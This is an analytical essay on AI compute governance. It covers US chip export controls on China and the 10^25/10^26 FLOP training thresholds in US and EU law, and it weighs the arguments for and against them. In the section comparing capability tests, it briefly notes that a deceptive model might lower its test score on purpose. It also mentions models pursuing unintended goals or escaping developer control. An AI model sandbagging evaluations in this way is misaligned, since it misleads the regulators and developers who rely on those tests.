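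US policy then tightened and later loosened during 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip sales to most of the world, and the Trump administration withdrew it in May. Three Chinese firms had meanwhile ordered about 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion. IFP's *The H20 Problem*, from a Washington think tank that wanted the sale stopped, called this over six times the size of the largest cluster then in existence. That comparison holds for the number of chips. In computing speed, 1.3 million H20s equal only about 200,000 H100s, though the equivalent is higher for inference. The Trump administration required licences for the H20 in April and agreed to grant them that summer. In December it said it would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip.

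The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* opposed loosening the rules on the H200. It calculated that three million of the chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Large sales did not immediately follow. In June 2026, ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* reported that Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers had overtaken Nvidia in China.

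### Smuggled, stockpiled and rented chips

Chinese companies have also obtained foreign compute in ways the rules didn't allow or didn't cover. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang had never before acknowledged that smugglers were getting Nvidia's advanced chips to China. Such an admission from the seller is strong evidence of smuggling. Huang insisted that Nvidia had followed the law.

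The hearing also showed that although chips are easy to count as they leave a factory, even their maker may not know where they are after a few resales. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang said the diversion happened after several sales, among customers of customers. Nvidia had tried to check its shipments to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer. The chips arrive inside computers that can stay in their boxes for weeks or months, and Nvidia came to believe that Megaspeed didn't want every box inspected. Nvidia's top lawyer then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating. Two bipartisan bills in Congress, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, would add export controls.

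Huawei's stockpile came from a different kind of evasion. A comment in the forum discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* says that Huawei used intermediaries to order processor dies, the bare silicon inside a chip, from TSMC, which was not supposed to supply it. According to the comment, these dies and imported memory were enough to make about 1.1 million Ascend 910C chips. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of these chips by the end of March 2026. If both figures are right, Huawei has used most of the stockpile, unless Chinese factories have been adding to it. A forum comment is weak evidence for the stockpile's size, but the episode still complicates the argument from concentration, because when one company does nearly all advanced production, a single failure to identify a customer can let through parts for a million chips.

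The largest gap in the controls may have been that they governed where chips went, so a Chinese company could legally rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade site's summary of a South China Morning Post report, puts this rented foreign compute at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026, about twelve times the capacity of Horinger, with a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that American officials can't know how China uses compute, or how it gets around the rules, unless someone is required to identify the customers.

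BIS acted on rentals in November 2026, three weeks after that forecast appeared. BIS (2026) presents its new rule as a way to stop companies getting around chip restrictions through remote computing in third countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that data centres and exporters must investigate who owns or controls their customers. Sellers also need new licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary saw a high risk of diversion. Companies with pending or continuing sales have 90 days to get these licences. It is too early to know whether the rule will reduce renting, but it shows that preventing someone from using a chip requires different rules from preventing them from obtaining one.

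### How many chips China can make

The controls would lose most of their effect if China could make enough good chips itself, but in late 2026 it was far from doing so. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the number of chips each company makes by the power of each chip and find that Huawei produces roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. Feith, in *AI American Dream*, says that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Feith supports the controls, but Huawei's own decisions also point to a shortage. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that in September 2026 the company put off selling its AI chips abroad because it couldn't make enough for customers at home.

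Memory has been the tightest limit. Epoch AI expects Chinese factories to make much more high-bandwidth memory by 2028, which would reduce Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable supply to a factor of 11. But by then Nvidia should get nine times as much compute as Huawei from each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply that year, giving it about as much memory as Nvidia, its chips would provide only a ninth of the compute. The projection assumes that Huawei will still be using older manufacturing methods, which depends on the controls on chipmaking machines staying in place.

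Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as buggy and badly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Some have trained models on domestic chips instead. Meituan, a Chinese technology company, says it used 50,000 of them to train a trillion-parameter model. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is technically plausible.

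These figures suggest that the supply chain is still concentrated enough for controls to matter, although the controls also encourage China to build a rival one. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reported in late 2025 that Chinese chips were already running popular models and beginning to train new ones. Sastry and colleagues had listed this kind of decoupling among the risks.

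### Did the controls hold Chinese developers back?

The evidence is strongest for the size of China's data centres. Horinger, one of the country's largest AI sites, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, or about 12 per cent at the top of Cottier and Bye's range. They attribute Huawei's weaker chips to the export controls. A shortage of electricity can't explain the gap, because China has plenty. They searched other Chinese sites and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, which is still far below what Colossus 2 has now.

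Chinese developers have complained about the shortage. IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." A chief executive might exaggerate this to encourage Washington to relent, but Huawei's inability to meet demand at home also suggests that chips are scarce.

Chinese developers look much less constrained when judged by their models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, says they stayed remarkably close to the American frontier for two years, and puts the gap at three to six months. He credits smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad, and distillation from American models. If he is right, the models stayed close partly because developers got around the controls, which would mean that compute mattered all along. Hugging Face gives another reason, that scarcity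 probably pushed Chinese developers towards methods that need less compute. If so, the controls may have sped up the spread of techniques that make them less effective.

The size of the controls' effect remains uncertain because nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built with free access to chips. The orders for 1.3 million H20s suggest they would have bought many more chips. Most likely, the controls greatly reduced the compute available in China and slowed its developers somewhat, while efficient methods, distillation and foreign chips made up much of the difference.

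A developer with far less hardware than its competitors can still reach the legal thresholds. If Horinger's chips were all used for one training run and performed as well as Meta's H100s did on Llama 3, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days, compared with less than three days for Colossus 2.

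## The training-compute lines written into law

A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP has legal duties in some places but not others. Since October 2023, officials and legislators have written a fixed amount of training compute into at least nine laws, orders, rules and bills, and all but one use 10^26. Only the EU's AI Act and a California law were in force in early December 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027.

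### Biden's executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required any company developing a model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to tell the federal government about its training plans, its security measures and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Owners of computing clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, also had to report them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, calls the order's training threshold the first "living example" of a compute threshold.

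The order had no revenue or cost condition, and it left open whether fine-tuning counted towards the total. Its thresholds applied only until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, which the department was to update regularly.

For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the line was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Specialised models can be dangerous with little compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug-design tool that researchers used to search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons agents. But even the lower line would not have covered MegaSyn, because it worked on small molecules rather than biological sequences.

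In September 2024 BIS, the agency responsible for the chip controls, proposed a rule to make the reporting regular. It had not finished the rule when President Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked the order. Grok-3, the first model above the line, came out the following month.

### The European presumption

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. The Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the leading ones, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains. The European Commission can also place a model trained with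 less compute under these rules, after weighing evidence such as its test results and number of users.

In Europe, then, a model's legal category depends on its capabilities, and the compute threshold determines who has to make the case about them. The American laws define a frontier model by training compute alone, regardless of how capable it turns out to be.

The European total includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training text. No revenue or cost condition applies. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2025.

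### Two American attempts that failed

California's Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, went much further than Biden's order. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down completely, hire an auditor every year and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute figures by regulation.

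The cost condition would have mattered more as chips got cheaper. At the working speed of 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million hours of H100 time, which costs more than $100 million only if an H100 rents for more than about $1.44 an hour. Below that price, the bill would not have covered a model trained with just over 10^26 FLOP, and the compute needed for coverage would have kept rising as prices fell further.

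Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even a model's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting.

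AlphaFold 2 and MegaSyn support Newsom's point about small models. But the compute line probably did not decide his veto, because a year later he signed a law with the same line and no provision for smaller models. The later law places a lighter burden on developers. It mainly requires them to publish and follow their safety plans, and it has no shutdown requirement or ban on releasing risky models.

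In January 2025 the Biden administration again used a threshold of 10^26 operations, this time in the AI Diffusion Framework. This BIS rule would have capped chip sales to most of the world, and it also required a licence to export the weights (the trained parameters) of models trained with more compute than the threshold. No model on the market was known to exceed it when BIS issued the rule. The rule exempted models whose weights anyone could already download, as well as closed models weaker than the best of those, so its scope would have narrowed as open models improved, without any amendment. BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, that it was rescinding the framework.

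### California, New York and Illinois

Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to exceed that threshold.

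SB 53 has two levels of duty. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It must also not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping its developer's control.

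"Large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates, have heavier duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Only large developers face the law's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, so a smaller frontier developer that never publishes its short report breaks the law but owes no such penalty.

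New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as legislators first passed it in 2025, differed by combining the 10^26 threshold with a compute cost of over $100 million. According to the National Law Review, it also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. The act defined "large developers" as those that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models.

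Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The new text (New York State Senate, 2026) adopts California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. It drops the cost condition and the rule on distilled models, and it uses California's revenue test to identify large developers. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

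The change from spending to revenue matters for start-ups funded by investors. A company that had spent $300 million on frontier training and earned $50 million would have been a large developer under the original act, but has only the basic duties under the amended one. New York remains stricter than California in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and large ones must file an ownership statement with a new office in the state's financial regulator.

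Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, also called SB 315, which passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Its compute line, counting rule and revenue test are the same as California's. It goes further than California's law by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and requires the developer to publish a redacted copy of the audit report (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The audits and the published safety plans start in 2028.

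### The federal bills

In June 2026 two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would apply much of the states' approach nationwide, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes an important difference from the states' approach. Under the draft, a company would need more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer, so a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell could train a model using far more than 10^26 operations and have no duties as a frontier developer. Large developers would need an audit by a federally licensed organisation within a year, and another every six months. The draft would also place a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models.

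Obernolte introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with Trahan among its sponsors. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of requirements. Any developer that passes 10^26 in training compute would have to publish a report on each model and report incidents. A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years, would also need a published safety plan and a yearly audit. If a developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed outside organisation would continuously assess whether it was keeping catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

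The FRONTIER Act's compute line would trigger paperwork and also limit which models the government could suspend. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days after a preliminary finding or a renewable period of up to 90 days after a full one. The power would cover only frontier models, so the Secretary could not use it against an equally dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations.

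Neither proposal has become law. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own rules on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports. Its sponsors aimed that clause at the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

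Both numbers date from 2023 and are easiest to understand by comparison with GPT-4, the strongest model of that year. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. By those estimates, GPT-4 was above the 10^25 line but reached only about a fifth of the 10^26 line.

Soon after negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, the European Commission said it had chosen the line because it captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and nobody yet understood their abilities well enough. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* also lists GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra above the line. The largest Llama 3.1 model, at 3.8 × 10^25, joined them in July 2024, a month after the EU adopted the Act.

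Biden's order gave no reason for 10^26, the figure that Anderljung and colleagues had suggested three months earlier. No known model exceeded it when Biden signed the order, so the main reporting duty applied only to future models. But a Chinese protein model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded the order's separate threshold for biological models. Published in July 2023, it had 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which comes to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or six times the threshold, although an American reporting rule had little force over a Chinese developer.

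Later American drafters mostly borrowed the 10^26 threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the high compute thresholds in American bills to Biden's order. Three state laws and two federal proposals agree on 10^26, but their agreement is weak evidence that the number is right because they share a source.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants a definition based on capabilities, says that the legal definitions have no strong technical basis. This is correct about danger, since nobody had measured a change in risk at 10^25 or 10^26, and neither the order nor the Commission's explanation reported such a measurement. But drafters had practical reasons for a high threshold. More than 200 models had passed 10^23 by the time of *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, which argues that a threshold that low would burden developers and regulators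 by covering general-purpose models that had not posed extreme risks. California's legislators also wanted to track the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. In the law's findings, they conceded that models from such companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need further legislation.

A fixed threshold also covers more models as training runs grow. In 2023 the 10^26 threshold exempted every model on the market. By the time California adopted it in September 2025, at least Grok-3 was above it. If the largest training runs kept growing 4.4-fold a year, a threshold as far ahead of them as 10^26 was in 2023 would have been about 1.7 × 10^27 when Newsom signed SB 53, and about 5 × 10^27 when Illinois passed its law. The states were therefore regulating current models with a number first chosen for the next generation.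 That may well be the better policy, but the findings in California's and New York's laws don't discuss the change.

### Who can move the lines

A regulator might need to raise a threshold because ordinary models eventually reach it, or lower it because better methods produce dangerous abilities with less compute. The measures differ in whether anyone can change their thresholds without a new law.

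| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Compute line (FLOP) | Revenue or cost test | Who can change the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological data | None | Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 | None | European Commission, up or down |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | 10^26; 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning | Compute cost over $100 million; over $10 million for fine-tuning | State agency, from 2027 |
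| AI Diffusion Framework | Rescinded May 2025 | 10^26 | None | Commerce Department |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for heavier duties | Legislature, with yearly advice |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Legislature, with yearly advice |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 2027; audits from 2028 | 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Legislature, with yearly advice |
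| Great American AI Act | Draft | 10^26 | Revenue over $50 million for any duty, $500 million for heavier ones | Congress, with yearly advice |
| FRONTIER Act | Before Congress | 10^26 | Revenue and AI spending for heavier duties | Commerce Department, upwards only |

The AI Act is the most flexible. The Commission can amend its threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and the Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. They could exempt weaker models as training runs grew, but would need Congress to change the law if a more efficient training method made models below 10^26 dangerous.

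SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether the law's definitions still fit the most advanced models. The department must prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that let a company know before training whether the law will cover it. These criteria favour a compute threshold over a test of abilities, which can't be run until the model exists.

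### One model under four laws

Suppose a company with $200 million in annual revenue trains a general-purpose model using 3 × 10^25 FLOP and releases it in Europe, California, New York and Illinois in early 2027.

In Europe the model's training compute is three times the threshold, and the company's modest revenue makes no difference. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25, then test and secure the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents. It can try to rebut the presumption, and it has a reasonable case if it used ordinary methods, since leading developers had trained with more compute two years earlier. The argument fails, and the duties still apply, if the company found a method efficient enough to match the best models.

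In the three states, the model uses less than a third of the compute needed to count as a frontier model, so the company's revenue doesn't matter. The company doesn't have to publish a report, assess catastrophic risk or tell a state about an incident, though California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with such models voluntarily. The same would be true if the model were trained unusually efficiently, because the state laws have no procedure for designating a model below the compute threshold.

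Now suppose the company improves the model with a further 8 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The states count that too, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the company becomes a frontier developer in all three. With revenue below $500 million, it only has to publish the short report and disclose critical incidents. It doesn't need a safety plan or, in Illinois, an audit, and it doesn't face the three laws' civil penalties, which apply only to large developers.

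Under the Great American AI Act, a federal proposal, the company would again have only the basic duties for the improved model. The FRONTIER Act, also a federal proposal, would require a safety plan and a yearly audit if the company had spent $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years.

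## The argument for using training compute as a first filter

Since nobody had measured a jump in danger at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, the case for using those numbers is indirect. A regulator wants to know which models might be dangerous before anyone has tested them, and training compute is a number the developer already has. Five premises have to hold, at least roughly, for that number to be useful:

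1. Training a model with more compute makes it more capable.
2. A more capable model has more potential to cause severe harm.
3. The compute needed for a given capability is stable enough for a fixed number to work.
4. Most of what a model can do comes from compute spent in training.
5. Developers can count training compute early, and outsiders can check the count.

The argument supports only the conclusion that a regulator can use a fixed amount of training compute to identify which models deserve a closer look. Better algorithms give reason to doubt the premise that a given amount of compute will keep producing about the same capability, and models that reason at length while answering give reason to doubt the premise that capability comes from training. Critics in 2024 also disputed the links from compute to capability and from capability to harm, and doubted that anyone could count training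 compute properly.

### Heim and Koessler's defence of a crude measure

Heim and Koessler (2024), both then at GovAI, made the most detailed defence of this approach in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. (The study by Erben and colleagues has the same main title.) They accept that training compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, because the two are connected through three imperfect links. More compute lowers a model's loss, lower loss tends to raise its capability, and higher capability tends to raise risk. Even if each link is fairly strong, the overall correlation can be much weaker. To take invented figures, if each link had a correlation of 0.8, with independent errors, compute and risk would correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

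Heim and Koessler defend compute anyway, because the measures that track risk better are much harder to use. They compare it with tests of a model's capabilities and with effective compute, which adjusts the physical total for improvements in algorithms:

| | Training compute | Capability tests | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to risk | Crude | Closer | Depends on the performance measure chosen |
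| Measurement | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Resistance to gaming | High, for a given training method | Low | Depends on the performance measure chosen |
| Known before training | Yes | No | No |
| Outside checks | Possible without seeing trade secrets | Difficult | Difficult |

Capability tests make a poor first filter, partly because failing a test is weak evidence that a model lacks the capability. Small changes in a question can change the answer, and a developer or a deceptive model might lower the score on purpose. Direct estimates of risk would be ideal, but they need data on harms that haven't happened yet. The number of users is known only after release. Parameter counts are misleading because a mixture-of-experts model can have many more parameters without being correspondingly more capable.

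Heim and Koessler conclude from this comparison that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and easier to reverse the duties it triggers should be. A developer that crosses a compute threshold should have to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks. Crossing the threshold can also justify early precautions, such as strong security during training, as long as the developer may drop them if the tests find little danger. The test results should then determine which lasting safeguards the model needs. Regulators in other fields already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and studies the ecological risk in detail only if it does.

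### Small models that beat larger ones

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker called the existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. At the time, she led the research lab of Cohere, a company that builds language models. Her main evidence against the link between compute and capability is that small models often beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B, one of Cohere's own models, outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years.

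These examples compare parameter counts, whereas the laws count operations, and developers now train small models on far more text than they used to. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 7 × 10^23 FLOP. BLOOM is 22 times its size but was trained on 366 billion tokens, which took only about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. When a smaller model like this performs better, greater training compute may be part of the reason.

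Falcon 180B is a counterexample. Training it on 3.5 trillion tokens took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about five times the total for Llama 3 8B. But Falcon came out in September 2023 and Llama 3 in April 2024, so the comparison mostly shows that developers learned to get more from each operation, which is a problem for any fixed threshold. It doesn't show that extra compute had stopped helping developers who were using the same methods. Both models were also well below 10^25 FLOP, so a European regulator would have had no reason to examine either one as a leading model.

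The best reply to Hooker on this point is *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay published in the AI newsletter Transformer the month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It grants that small models sometimes beat large ones, but points out that the strongest language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. A first filter mainly needs the strongest models to be above the threshold, so it can still work if the capabilities of weaker models don't closely track their training compute.

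Later statistics support both sides. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that training compute explains 32 per cent of the difference in performance across all the models studied. Lasting differences between companies explain another 14 to 34 per cent, and peculiarities of individual models 32 to 47 per cent. More compute still strongly predicts better performance. A regulator can therefore expect a model trained with 10^26 operations to be stronger than one trained with 10^24 in the same period, but would learn little from the difference between 8 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25.

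Hooker also objected that nobody could justify a particular number, because scaling laws are unreliable for specific abilities. Code generation has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have improved erratically. Researchers often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models, because each data point requires training a model. Heim and Koessler agree that the right level is very uncertain, but they reply that Hooker neglects the purpose of a threshold, since a law that only requires tests doesn't have to set its threshold exactly where danger begins. This answers the objection about imprecision, but not Hooker's warning about dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

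She proposed a threshold that moves automatically. Each year, regulators would examine the top 5 to 10 per cent of models on an index that combines compute with other signs of risk, such as scores on biology tests. This would guarantee a steady number of models and keep up with the field. But developers couldn't know before training whether the rules would apply to them, because their ranking would depend on test results and on what other companies released.

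*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), whose title refers to a leading machine-learning conference, found no consensus on compute thresholds in the research literature. Some researchers support well-designed thresholds, some want governments to avoid them, and others would accept them only alongside measures more closely tied to risk.

### When a weak model is dangerous

Heim and Koessler give two reasons why more capable models should pose more risk. People can misuse a stronger model for worse things, and it could do more damage if it pursued goals its developers didn't intend. People also rely on stronger models more, so failures matter more. But stronger models can also be more accurate and harder to trick, which makes some failures rarer, and they say nobody can yet tell which effect is larger. Risk also depends on how many people want to cause harm and how well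 society can defend itself, and training compute measures neither.

Hooker adds that two models can have the same compute total even if only one has had safety training. This is a strong objection to treating compute as a measure of actual risk, but a weaker one to the premise, which concerns potential for harm. Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the ability to fulfill them can remain, and anyone who obtains the parameters can try to train the refusals away.

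Specialised biology models are the hardest case because they can be dangerous without being generally capable. MegaSyn and AlphaFold 2, for example, needed little compute. According to Heim and Koessler, biological tools generally take about a hundredth of the training compute of general-purpose models, and the quality of their data matters much more. At the prices Heim and Koessler used, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, so 10^23 would cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford. A threshold low enough to catch most of these tools would cover far more developers than a regulator could supervise.

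Hooker found problems with the lower threshold of 10^23 that Biden's executive order set for biological models. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it, and many others were within a factor of ten, yet these models didn't appear clearly riskier than their predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold, and face only the order's general one, by keeping biological sequences to less than half of the training data. Galactica, a science model with 120 billion parameters, could already work with biological sequences even though they weren't its main training material.

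Heim and Koessler are themselves unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology. Researchers have published little on scaling laws for biological tools, and without such laws it is hard to infer what a tool can do from the compute used to train it. Thresholds may work better for language models trained on biological data, such as ESM3, though the evidence on them is also thin.

Heim and Koessler make the argument only for general-purpose models, so these cases don't refute it. MegaSyn also produced only designs, and a person would still have had to make the chemicals. But a government that wants protection from biological or chemical weapons can't get it from a general compute threshold, wherever it sets the number. It needs other rules for specialised tools.

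### What is hard to count

Adding up the operations in one ordinary training run is easy, but it gets harder when a model draws on work done by other models or companies. Hooker objected in 2024 that the laws didn't say how to count such cases and that developers could exploit the gaps. The European Commission filled many of these gaps with its guidelines of July 2025. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

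The compute used to generate artificial training text counts toward a model's total only if the text is private, because developers may be unable to tell public artificial text from other public text. Two identical models could therefore have different totals if one developer generated the text privately and the other found the same text online.

Distillation creates a larger gap. Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 400 billion parameters, using 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Generating 2 trillion tokens of private text with the teacher, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, takes 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The company then trains a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the teacher's text, which takes another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's legal total is 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the European threshold, because the teacher's own training doesn't count. If the company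 offers the teacher in Europe, the heavier duties apply to the teacher but not to the student, even if the student has learned most of the teacher's worrying capabilities.

When a developer merges several models by averaging their parameters, or starts a new model from an old one's parameters, the compute used to train all of them counts toward the total. Training on text from an earlier model mostly doesn't add that model's compute to the total.

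Modified models need a further rule, because thousands of people adapt models that someone else trained. The Commission generally treats the modifier as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original's compute use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model already classed as a systemic risk, this is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The rule spares small companies but can produce odd results. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the European threshold. But the second company used less than a third of the original's compute, so by these criteria neither company has to notify anyone.

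A developer that keeps improving its own model gets no such allowance. The Commission treats all development after the start of the main pre-training run as work on the same model, so the total keeps growing after release and may cross the threshold later. The total excludes compute for reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute because fine-tuning added little at the time, scaling laws described only pre-training, and recounting for every adapted version would be a burden. That advice is now outdated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and the compute a model uses while answering have both become more important. European and state laws count reinforcement learning, which addresses the first of these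 changes but not the second.

Counting training compute separately for each model leaves some of Hooker's questions without a good answer. Many products pass a request through several models in turn, or let models use tools and work with one another. The combined system can do things that none of its parts can, even though each part may be below the threshold.

### Who checks the count

Developers can estimate training compute early enough for it to serve as a first filter. They have to reserve chips and plan the size of a model well in advance, and the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, they must notify the Commission then; otherwise, they must keep tracking the total during training.

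Outside parties could check a developer's training compute total, but the laws mostly don't provide for this. Heim and Koessler suggest that cloud companies could confirm a customer's total, but a company that trains in its own data centre has no cloud provider to do so. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the existing regimes rely on developers' self-reported figures. No regulator has an independent technical way to confirm a total or to establish that a developer has disclosed all the relevant training runs.

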